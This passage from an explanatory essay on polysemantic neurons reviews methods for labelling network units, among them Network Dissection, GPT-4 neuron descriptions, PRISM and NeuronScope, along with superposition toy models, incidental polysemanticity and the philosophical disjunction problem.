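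The automatic labels were reasonably good where the concepts suited the units. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge labels for units that human raters had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection had few labels for the simple colours and textures that matter there.

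A more serious limitation for polysemantic units is that the method gives each unit only one label. Several concepts can pass the 0.04 threshold for one unit, but Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring one, so a small difference in scores could decide whether a unit like 4e:55 was labeled "cat" or "car". The method also can't find a concept missing from the collection.

### The butterfly unit

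These measures can disagree sharply about the same unit. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared the measures on more than 5,000 hidden units of AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

Unit fc6.1199 looks like a detector for monarch butterflies when judged by the photographs that activated it most. Of the top 60, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 0.98, and the unit's class selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the collection, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold would catch more monarchs, but also many photographs of other things. At the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, more than 99% of the photographs that passed did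 not show a monarch.

The 99% sounds worse than it is, because the collection has about 580 other photographs for every monarch. Suppose a unit were active for 90% of the monarchs and only 5% of the other photographs. It would be active for about 1,100 monarchs and 36,000 others, so 97% of the photographs that activated it would still show something else. The low hit rate is better evidence against calling fc6.1199 a butterfly detector, because it doesn't depend on how rare butterflies are.

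The class selectivity index also has weaknesses. Many units have an activation of exactly zero for most photographs, so the few photographs that do activate a unit can dominate an average. If a unit were activated by one photograph of a lamp and nothing else, its index for lamps would be the maximum of 1. A unit that was active for everything, but always slightly more active for lamps, would have an index close to 0 even though all its top responses were to lamps. A real unit, fc7.0, had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common category among its top responses was orangutans, which made up only 14% of them.

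Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualisation, the method that Olah and colleagues had used on 4e:55. They generated images that strongly activated particular units and asked volunteers whether each set of images had an object, animal or place in common. Fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers they tested got a yes from at least 80% of the volunteers. For one of these units, the volunteers saw dogs in the images and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class selectivity index pointed to computer monitors.

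They then took the units with the highest overlap scores for buses in three newer networks. Of the 100 photographs that activated each unit most, 0, 27 and 53 showed buses. This comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, because they counted whole photographs rather than positions and used a new collection in which only 300 of 100,000 photographs showed buses. Even so, a good bus detector should have at least one bus among its top 100.

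Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they admitted that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. Their results are stronger evidence that the units were given the wrong names than that the units aren't detectors. They tested AlexNet's hidden units against the 1,000 categories that the network has to output, but a hidden unit need not match any of them. They suggested that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. If so, the unit might detect that feature, say orange patches with black edges, very well even though it detects monarchs poorly.

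### The same unit on different pictures

A name can also change because the pictures do, and the invented unit U shows how. Suppose a collection contains 4% cats, 2% car fronts, 1% foxes and 93% other things. According to its table, U is active for 90% of cats, 80% of car fronts, 10% of foxes and 0.1% of everything else. The share of the collection that both belongs to each kind and activates U is:

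- cats: 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.0360
- car fronts: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0160
- foxes: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010
- other: 0.93 × 0.001 = 0.0009

These add up to 0.0539, so when U is active, the picture shows a cat with probability 0.0360/0.0539, or about 67%, and a car with probability about 30%. Someone who had to give U a single name would choose "cat".

Now suppose the pictures come from a street camera, with 0.5% cats, 20% car fronts, 0.1% foxes and 79.4% other things. Cats contribute 0.0045 to a total of 0.1654, and car fronts contribute 0.1600. When U is active, the picture shows a car about 97% of the time. The other measures change too. (The overlap scores here count whole pictures instead of positions.)

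| Measure | Mixed collection | Street images |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cat when U is active | 67% | 3% |
| Probability of a car when U is active | 30% | 97% |
| Class selectivity index for cats | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Class selectivity index for cars | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Overlap score for cats | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Overlap score for cars | 0.28 | 0.78 |

U's weights are the same in both columns, and so is its response to any given picture. Yet by every measure, "cat" is the better label in one collection and "car" in the other. On the street images, the overlap score for cats is below the 0.04 threshold, so a researcher who had only those images wouldn't list cats among U's triggers. Using the network's training pictures to choose the label would make it a claim about the unit's history, and nothing in U's responses shows that those pictures are the right ones to use.

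Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found something similar in a real network. BERT is a language model whose final layer represents a sentence with the activations of 768 neurons. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a band signing a contract. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

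Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were the ones that activated a unit most strongly or a random draw. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random weighted mixtures of neurons also produced patterns, in 82% of sets, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit with a meaning of its own.

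In image networks, single units detect a wider range of concepts than random mixtures of those units do. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures that together carried the same information, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between collections. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron responds to. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, as the 14% for random sets suggests.

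BERT's neurons may still have stable meanings. For just under 2% of neuron and word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased, in each of the four collections. But the top ten sentences are a poor place to look for such a trend. They also can't show whether neuron 221 has three unrelated triggers or one that is hard to describe.

### Names that contain "or"

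A natural way to name a unit with several triggers is to allow the word "or" in its name. Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection in this way in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their program scores each label on its own for a unit and keeps the ten best. It then combines these with other labels using AND, OR and NOT, scores the results, and keeps the ten best again. It repeats this step until the formulas are ten labels long.

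For U on the mixed collection, "cat" has an overlap score of 0.62 and "cat OR car" has 0.84. Adding "OR fox" lowers the score to 0.75, because U is inactive for most foxes. The search can therefore use the score to decide when to stop adding alternatives. This only works for alternatives that appear in the collection, since adding "OR fox" would leave the score unchanged if there were no foxes.

Mu and Andreas applied the program to 512 units in a network that recognises scenes. The average score of the best formula rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Some improvement was to be expected, since the program could still use a single label when that scored best. The higher score is still low, so even the longer formulas leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained.

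The individual formulas are more informative. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-label formula for the same unit scores 0.17 and lists pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label. The pictures that activate another unit all contain vertical rails, but its formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", makes it look like a typical polysemantic unit. The collection had no label for vertical rails, so the program could only list things that have them.

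Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, including the one for rails, the labels had no obvious connection in meaning, but the pictures had something visible in common. The formula alone doesn't distinguish these units from the polysemantic ones. Mu and Andreas had to do that by eye, so the 31% depends on how well they spotted common features.

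### Descriptions written by a language model

A fixed set of labels will always leave things out, so an alternative is to describe units in ordinary language. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activations marked, and wrote a short description. Given only that description and some other text, it then predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation.

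Most of the descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, suggests that a short description might fail because the neuron represents many different concepts, or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low score doesn't show which is the case.

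A high score does not guarantee that a description is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, taken from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing things that fit each description and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for things that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the description.

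Across these 300 neurons, a neuron was active on average for 64% of the things that fit its description, and only 50% of the things that activated it fit the description. The neuron described as "days of the week" was active for a test sentence containing "Wednesday" but not for one containing "Thursday", and it was also active for a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Higher scores from GPT-4 didn't go with better results on the new tests (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores covered a narrow range, which makes any relation harder to see.

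Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score so well. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used the five passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the description fits them. The mistake would show only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five will. A description that is wrong about half of what it covers would therefore almost always get a perfect score.

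Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 such measures and found this kind of bias in most of them. In their first example, a neuron is tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active for the first three. The best name is "pet". If a researcher looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" fits just as well, because all three show animals. If the researcher looks only at pictures that fit the name, "dog" is perfect, because both dogs activate the neuron. The overlap score counts both kinds of mistake, and gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

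Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took the correct set of labels for a unit and either deleted half of them at random or doubled their number by adding random ones. A trustworthy measure should give the altered set a lower score. Only five of the 18 measures reliably did so, including the overlap score and the ordinary correlation. When they calculated the correlation on a mixture of top and random passages, as Bills and colleagues had, adding labels lowered the score for only about 60% of units. This version therefore tends to favour names that are too general. The class selectivity index was not among the 18, but a simpler measure that also compares average activations had the opposite bias, towards names that are too specific.

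A measure that favours specific names is particularly misleading for a polysemantic unit. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the name "cat" is too specific, but such a measure may not penalise it for leaving out the cars.

Ordinary language is also vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions, such as one about pizza and related food items. It's unclear whether that covers pasta, mozzarella, or only pizza toppings. Many apparent failures of such a description can be explained away by reading it more broadly or more narrowly, so it is a weak prediction. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language, such as computer code, might work better.

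They also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that affect GPT-2 XL's answers. They replaced neurons' activations with those from a different input, such as one with a different year, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, groups of neurons with the right description had no more effect than groups chosen at random. They found no task where changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. So we may learn little about a neuron's role even from an accurate description of what activates it.

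### Several descriptions for one unit

Newer methods allow a unit to have more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), presents a method that samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, rather than using only the top few. Another network is used to sort the passages into five groups by similarity, and a language model describes what the most active passages in each group have in common. The method then measures how similar the five descriptions are. If they are nearly the same, the neuron probably responds to one kind of thing.

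OpenAI had earlier listed one of the tested neurons as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, indefinite articles and opinions. To check the similarity measure, seven people described and rated the groups for eight neurons and other units. Their ratings broadly agreed with the program's.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten passages that fit it, and compared the neuron's activity on these with its activity on 1,000 random passages. The score is the probability that a passage written to fit the description activates the neuron more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron scored 0.85 on average, while the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues scored 0.64.

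The comparison makes PRISM look better than it is, because choosing the best of five descriptions after scoring them would raise the result even if each were no better than the old one. The average over all five was 0.65, practically the same as 0.64. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the average was 0.52, close to chance, while a competing method with one description scored 0.55. These averages suggest many descriptions don't correspond to real triggers. Kopf and colleagues found that using more groups raised the best score but lowered the average.

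The scoring also uses only text written to fit the description, so it can't detect a trigger that the description leaves out. For U, "cat" would score well without any mention of cars. This is reasonable enough when each description is supposed to cover just one trigger, but the score doesn't show whether the five descriptions together cover every trigger.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model writes a long, inclusive account of the passages that activate a neuron, then splits it into separate conditions. Another program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group. The language model then rewrites each chosen condition up to five times, using the correlation between predicted and real activations as feedback.

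Liu and colleagues tested NeuronScope on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The average number of meanings per neuron was between 2.2 and 5.5, depending on the model and layer. Average scores were between 0.39 and 0.66, and rewriting the descriptions using feedback accounted for roughly 0.05 to 0.10 of that. This shows that feedback improves a description, but not that several descriptions are better than one, because the scored comparison was with a version of NeuronScope without the rewriting, which also gives several descriptions. They compared NeuronScope with a single-description method only through examples.

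The examples also cast some doubt on the count of meanings. An earlier method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of particular American cities, including Rolla, Corvallis and Auburn. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the word "Rolla", names of towns with notable institutions, and names of any towns anywhere. Each is a special case of the next, so the three triggers are related. The program groups sentences that describe the neuron, so it may count two ways of describing one trigger as two meanings.

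In PRISM, the groups depend on which passages another network rates as similar. Neither method has a neutral way to decide what counts as one thing, the question Plaut and McClelland raised with their tulips and toast. Both give much smaller numbers than the 50 to 150 things per cell that some researchers estimated for the human medial temporal lobe, but the figures aren't comparable, because one PRISM description can cover thousands of different words and PRISM can never report more than five descriptions.

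### A list, an "or" or a broader term

When a description has several parts, we have to ask whether they belong together. U could have two names, "cat" and "car", or the single name "cat or car", or a name for something broader, such as two bright round patches with a narrower part between them.

Unlike the other names, the broader name implies that U will also respond to things that are neither cats nor cars but have the right shape, such as a doorway with a lamp on each side. If it does, the broader name is better, and "cat or car" was just a list of the examples that happened to be in the collection. Otherwise the broader name is wrong, however well it fits the original pictures. Mu and Andreas's rails unit should respond to a balcony railing if their reading is right. For their sports-field unit, the clumsy list is more accurate than the natural phrase, because "sports field" implies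 a response to football fields, which the formula excludes.

Inputs that activate the same unit sometimes share an association with a particular output rather than a topic. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. One of its units was active when the second sentence contained "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping". In the training examples, sentences containing these words often contradicted the sentence before. The name "activities" would be too broad, because it would wrongly predict a response to hundreds of other verbs. Someone who looked only for a shared topic would miss the link to contradiction and might call the unit polysemantic.

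Testing U on new pictures can't show whether it should have two names, "cat" and "car", or the single name "cat or car". Both descriptions cover exactly the same pictures, so they must get the same score on any measure of how well the whole description fits. But only the two separate names allow U to mean "cat" by mistake when the picture shows a car.

Every method in this section also treats a mismatch between a unit's name and its activations as an error in the name, never in the unit. If U is named "cat" but is also active for a car, these methods change the name to "cat or car". That is sensible if the aim is to predict activations, but it rules out the possibility that U represents cats and responds to cars by mistake. The same procedure would name a smoke alarm "smoke or burnt toast" instead of treating its response to toast as a false alarm.

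## Why a unit comes to respond to several things

The smoke alarm's response to toast is easier to judge once we know that its sensor detects fine particles, which both toasters and fires produce. Knowing why U responds to both cats and cars would help us judge its response too.

U could respond to both cats and cars for at least five reasons. Cats and cars may share a property that nobody has noticed, or they may produce similar activity in the layer below. The response to cars may be an error that training never removed. The network may have more features to store than units to store them in, so features have to share units. Or U may respond to both because of the random weights it started with. All five could produce the same response profile, but they support different answers about what U represents.

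### A property that observers missed

A unit can represent one broad thing but seem to respond to several unrelated things because observers lack the concept that connects them. For example, a unit that tracked entropy, a physical measure of disorder, would respond when a gas warms up and also when two gases mix at a constant temperature. A researcher who knew no thermodynamics would probably call it polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues allow for such cases when they discuss what a feature is. They say that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that people don't yet understand, and they would still want to count that structure as a feature.

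In text, the missed property can be as simple as the word itself. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" both in a sentence about a lender and in a sentence about a river. Standard measures count it as polysemantic, but Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that it may just be detecting the word. (Polysemy is the linguists' term for a word's having several meanings.)

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether sharing a word or sharing a meaning has more effect on how similarly a language model's hidden units respond to two sentences. They took 407 words with at least two senses from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. Some pairs of sentences used the same word in different senses, while others used different words with the same meaning. In all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, sharing a word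 made the hidden units' activity more similar than sharing a meaning did.

They also looked at individual neurons in the smallest version of GPT-2. For each word, they picked the neurons that responded to it most consistently and most distinctively, without using the sense labels. Of these "form detectors", 67.3% were sense-blind, meaning their average activation differed by less than half a standard deviation between two senses of the word. Only 0.1% clearly distinguished the senses. A sense-blind neuron for "bank" tracks only the word, though it looks polysemantic to someone who sorts its triggers by meaning.

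Ait Hou and Hwa then tried ablation, fixing groups of 142 neurons at their average activation and measuring the change in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise means that the model got worse. These are the averages for 53 words:

| Neurons fixed at their average | Change for sentences with sense A | Change for sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
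| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Chosen at random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the neurons selective for one sense mainly harmed predictions for that sense. For the sense-blind neurons, the gap between the two senses was 0.24, no larger than the 0.32 for random neurons, which fits the claim that sense-blind neurons don't distinguish between senses. But ablating them hardly changed GPT-2's predictions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them to recognise words. A simple classifier could also identify the word with roughly 85% accuracy from either sense-blind or random neurons.

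Word ambiguity probably explains only a small share of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for it, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2 lost the label, and 10.4% did on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 best detectors for each word. But a layer has only 3,072 neurons, so with 407 words, some neurons must be among the 50 best for several words. A neuron that responds alike to two meanings of "bank" may also respond to several unrelated words, which ambiguity doesn't explain.

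### Similar inputs and plain errors

A unit's response depends on the activity it receives, so it responds similarly to two inputs if they produce similar activity in the layer below, even if people see no likeness between them. In the first half of an image classifier, a cat and a car might activate many of the same units for rounded shapes and shiny surfaces. If U's weights fit the pattern for cats, U would represent cats, and its response to cars would be a side effect, like the "blue" unit's response to "blur".

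The response to cars could also be an error that training failed to remove. Suppose its only effect is to make the network slightly more likely to mistake a car for a cat. It might survive if the training pictures included few cars or if training stopped early, and that would again support the view that U represents cats. But U is active for four in five car fronts. If the network was trained on many cars, such a frequent error would hurt its performance unless later layers compensated for it, and training would normally reduce it. Error is a more natural explanation for the one in a thousand other pictures that activate U.

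It is hard to call a response an error without a standard of correctness, but in a toy model we know the correct output for every input, so we can calculate the errors exactly.

### Five features in two units

The superposition explanation starts with a network that could use far more features than it has units, but where most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to test whether a network in this situation would make features share units. The model's only task is to pass a list of features through a narrow hidden layer and reproduce the list at the output.

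The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The hidden layer computes h = Wx, where the matrix W has one row for each hidden unit and one column for each feature. The output layer uses the same weights in reverse and adds a constant, or bias, to each sum:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training reduces the squared difference between output and input, with more weight on features that the experimenters have marked as important.

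Now take five features and two hidden units. Each column of W holds two numbers, so we can draw it as an arrow in a plane, and this arrow is the feature's direction. Five arrows can't all be at right angles to one another in a plane, so some have to overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. If every arrow has length 1 and the arrow for feature 1 lies along the axis of the first hidden unit, the weights of the two units are the cosines and sines of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees:

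h₁ = x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

h₂ = 0.95x₂ + 0.59x₃ − 0.59x₄ − 0.95x₅

All five features affect the first unit, so its activity alone is ambiguous. A value of 0.31 could mean that feature 1 is weakly present or that feature 2 is fully present. The second unit distinguishes these cases, because its value is 0 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

To recover a feature, the output layer measures how far h points along that feature's arrow. For feature 1, this is h₁. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, and the biases are zero. The five sums are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which ReLU turns into 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31. The correct output would be 1 followed by four zeros. The two values of 0.31 are interference, caused by the overlap between neighbouring arrows.

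The pentagon is worthwhile only because of the ReLU. Without it, an input with a single feature at full strength would produce two squared errors of 0.31² and two of 0.81², which add up to 1.5. The total for all five such inputs would be 7.5. A network that gave two features a unit each and ignored the other three would have a total error of only 3. The ReLU removes the negative interference, which reduces the pentagon's total to about 0.95.

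A negative bias can remove the remaining interference. If the arrows are 1.2 long and each bias is −0.45, a feature at full strength comes out as 1 and its neighbours come out as 0. But the bias also makes weak features too weak, so a value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned a slight negative bias of this sort.

### Why rare features can share

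Sharing causes bigger problems when several features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in feature 2's direction. The hidden layer is then in the same state as if feature 2 were present alone with a value of 0.62, so no later layer could distinguish the two inputs.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If the five features occur independently and each is present in half of all inputs, 81% of inputs contain two or more of them, compared with only about 2% if each is present in 5% of inputs.

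*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out the trade-off between sharing a single hidden unit between two features and dedicating it to one. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. The shared unit has weights of 1 and −1, so positive activity means one feature and negative activity means the other. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which gives an average squared error of 2p². A dedicated unit would miss the other feature every time it appeared, so its error would be p. The two errors are equal when p is 0.5, but when p is 0.05, the shared unit has an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the dedicated unit.

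Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units to represent five features of varying importance, and the results matched this reasoning. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

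The hidden units in these networks have no activation function, so nothing ties a feature to a particular unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to store ten features in five hidden units, each with a ReLU. When features were present in at least half of the inputs, every unit responded to a single feature. When they were present in 20% to 50%, three units still did, and the other two shared three features. At 5% to 8%, all five units were polysemantic. These were the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting, so a typical network may show a less clear pattern. But they show that the same design can produce monosemantic or polysemantic units depending on how rare the features are.

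Which features share a unit also depends on the data. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite arrows, while features that always occurred together got arrows at right angles if there was room. When there was too little room, the networks sometimes merged them. In one experiment, a network had to fit three pairs of features into two hidden units, and the two features in each pair always occurred together. The network kept all six features distinct when the pairs were rare, but stored only the sum of each pair when each was present in 25% to 50% of inputs. A unit that carried such a sum, perhaps of fur and ears, would represent the combination rather than either feature.

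Superposition leaves a network vulnerable to attack. An attacker can make a small change to the input that adds a little of many overlapping features, all of which push one output in the same direction. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related test by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in which all 1,000 attacks failed once the network had as many dimensions as classes to tell apart.

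If superposition explains U's responses, it is probably best to say that U represents nothing by itself, and that cats and cars each correspond to a direction, a pattern over many units. The toy model can't show that "cat" and "car" are the right features, though, because its designers supplied the list of features, and nobody has such a list for a real network.

### Superposition without polysemantic units, and the reverse

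Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a unit's responses, and superposition is one possible explanation of it, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Polysemantic units can exist without superposition. Suppose two units store two features like this:

u₁ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

u₂ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

The first unit responds equally to both features, which may be as unrelated as cats and cars. The network mixes the two features across its units, but it has as many units as features. The features' directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover both values exactly.

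Superposition can occur without polysemantic units in parts of a network that have no units in the usual sense. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can hold many more features than it has numbers. The numbers don't pass through individual activation functions, so Elhage and colleagues don't call them neurons, and it makes little sense to ask what one of them responds to. In a layer of ordinary units, superposition always makes some units respond to more than one feature, because there are too few units for each feature to have its own.

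### Sharing by accident

Units can also become polysemantic even when a network has plenty of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the network's random initial weights.

For any feature, some unit happens to start with the largest weight. Training strengthens the feature's weights in proportion to their size, so the gap between this weight and the others grows. Lecomte and colleagues also penalised the network for spreading a feature over many units, which drove the smaller weights to zero and left only one unit representing the feature. Sometimes the same unit starts with the largest weight for two features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and it may end up representing both.

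With n features and m units, the chance that two given features start with the same leading unit is 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. In half of the pairs that share a leading unit, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training pushes the weaker one out. In the other half, the signs are opposite and the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so training does not separate the features. This leaves about n²/4m shared units. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared units in a network with 256 units and 4 in a network with 4,096. Networks trained at these sizes matched the formula well.

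The toy model convincingly shows that a unit can come to respond to several things without a shortage of units, but it differs from real networks in ways that matter here. Only one feature was present at a time during training. A picture with both a dog and an aeroplane would cause an error in a shared unit, and enough of these pictures might lead training to separate the two. The shared units were also positive for one feature and negative for the other, whereas 4e:55 responds strongly and positively to both cats and cars.

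The sign of a unit's activity affects what the unit represents. A unit that is positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes represents two things, and its activity alone shows which one applies. If a unit were positive for both by accident, and no other unit carried either feature, the rest of the network would have no information to distinguish dogs from aeroplanes, so "dog or aeroplane" would be the better description.

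### Tests in trained networks

There is less evidence for superposition in large language models than its popularity suggests. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues described it as a hypothesis about these models, not an established fact. They pointed out that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't show that superposition produced them.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports the most direct test in large models. It examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The final layer has a direction for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model can produce, and more than 50,000 of these directions have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between them was roughly 1 divided by the number of dimensions, as expected if the directions were spread evenly. This is good evidence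 that tokens are in superposition, but with so many tokens, some overlap was unavoidable. The test also does not cover the hidden units, which are the ones researchers find polysemantic.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, studied hidden units in a small language model trained on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active at a time, which forced them to specialise. A second model read a description of a neuron and guessed which new passages would activate it. Its guesses were right 87% of the time for these neurons, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance.

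Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce what one of the specialised layers did. Most of each neuron's activity in the smaller layer corresponded to a mixture of about 150 specialised neurons. One neuron mixed four specialised neurons that dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". So compression can produce polysemantic neurons from features that a network learned from real text. But they imposed the compression, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training of a large model does something similar.

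Another of their results suggests that a shortage of units is not the whole explanation. Ordinary networks with 256, 1,024 and 8,192 neurons in each layer scored 57%, 61% and 67% on the guessing test. If neurons were polysemantic only because there were too few of them, having 32 times as many should have helped more. Limiting how many neurons could be active at once raised the score from 67% to 87% without adding any. The widest ordinary network may still have been short of units, since it could have used the extra room to store more features.

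The way training measures error also affects how many features a unit responds to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When they trained it on squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which makes one large mistake much worse than many small ones, each unit served 10 to 12 features. They also transferred the pattern of activity for one feature to the units that served another. In every pair they tested, the output switched to the second feature. This is strong evidence that the pattern carried the feature in that network, though the network is very small.

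### Telling the causes apart

Changing the inputs, the training or the network might reveal why U responds to cats and cars, but collecting more pictures of the same kinds won't.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it | What the unit would represent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed property | New inputs that have the property, but belong to none of the known categories, activate the unit | The broader property |
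| Similarity | The triggers produce overlapping activity in the layer below, and the response weakens steadily as inputs move away from one best case | The best case |
| Plain error | The response makes the network's output worse, and more training on such inputs weakens it | Only the triggers for which the response is useful |
| Superposition | The layer stores more recoverable features than it has units, and other units show which feature is present | Nothing by itself |
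| Accident | Networks with units to spare combine different triggers when they start from different random weights | Each trigger separately, or "one or the other" |

Retraining a network from new random weights is a good way to test whether a combination is accidental, because the other causes should produce some of the same combinations each time. Even superposition should do this to some extent, since which features shared a direction in the toy models depended on which ones occurred together in the data.

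Adding units is less informative, because it should reduce sharing whether the cause is superposition or, by the n²/4m formula, accident. A better test is to find the features' directions and check whether there are more of them than units. When nobody knows the features in advance, researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of candidate directions. Barez and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features isn't enough to confirm superposition.

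According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers have not yet measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. Several causes may also affect the same unit. U could respond weakly to foxes because they resemble cats, strongly to cars because of superposition, and to one in a thousand other pictures by mistake. What its activity represents might then differ for each row of its response profile.

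## Information and the disjunction problem

Finding out why U responds to cars takes retraining, new pictures or a close look at the layer below. It would be much simpler if a unit's content depended only on what activates it, whatever the reason. Philosophers have developed theories of this kind since the 1970s. The theories were meant for brain states such as perceptions, but most of them apply easily to artificial units. The main difficulty with them is that they can count few of a unit's responses as mistakes.

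### A horse, or a cow at night

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. On a slightly different version, based on information, it represents whatever is most likely to be present when the state is active.

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. You look out of the window at night, see a cow and take it for a horse. Suppose that some state of your brain is active whenever you see a horse, and that the cow has now activated it. The simplest theory leads to an odd conclusion:

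1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause this state, and so do cows at night.
3. So the state represents "horse or cow at night".
4. A state is mistaken only if it is active when the thing it represents isn't there.
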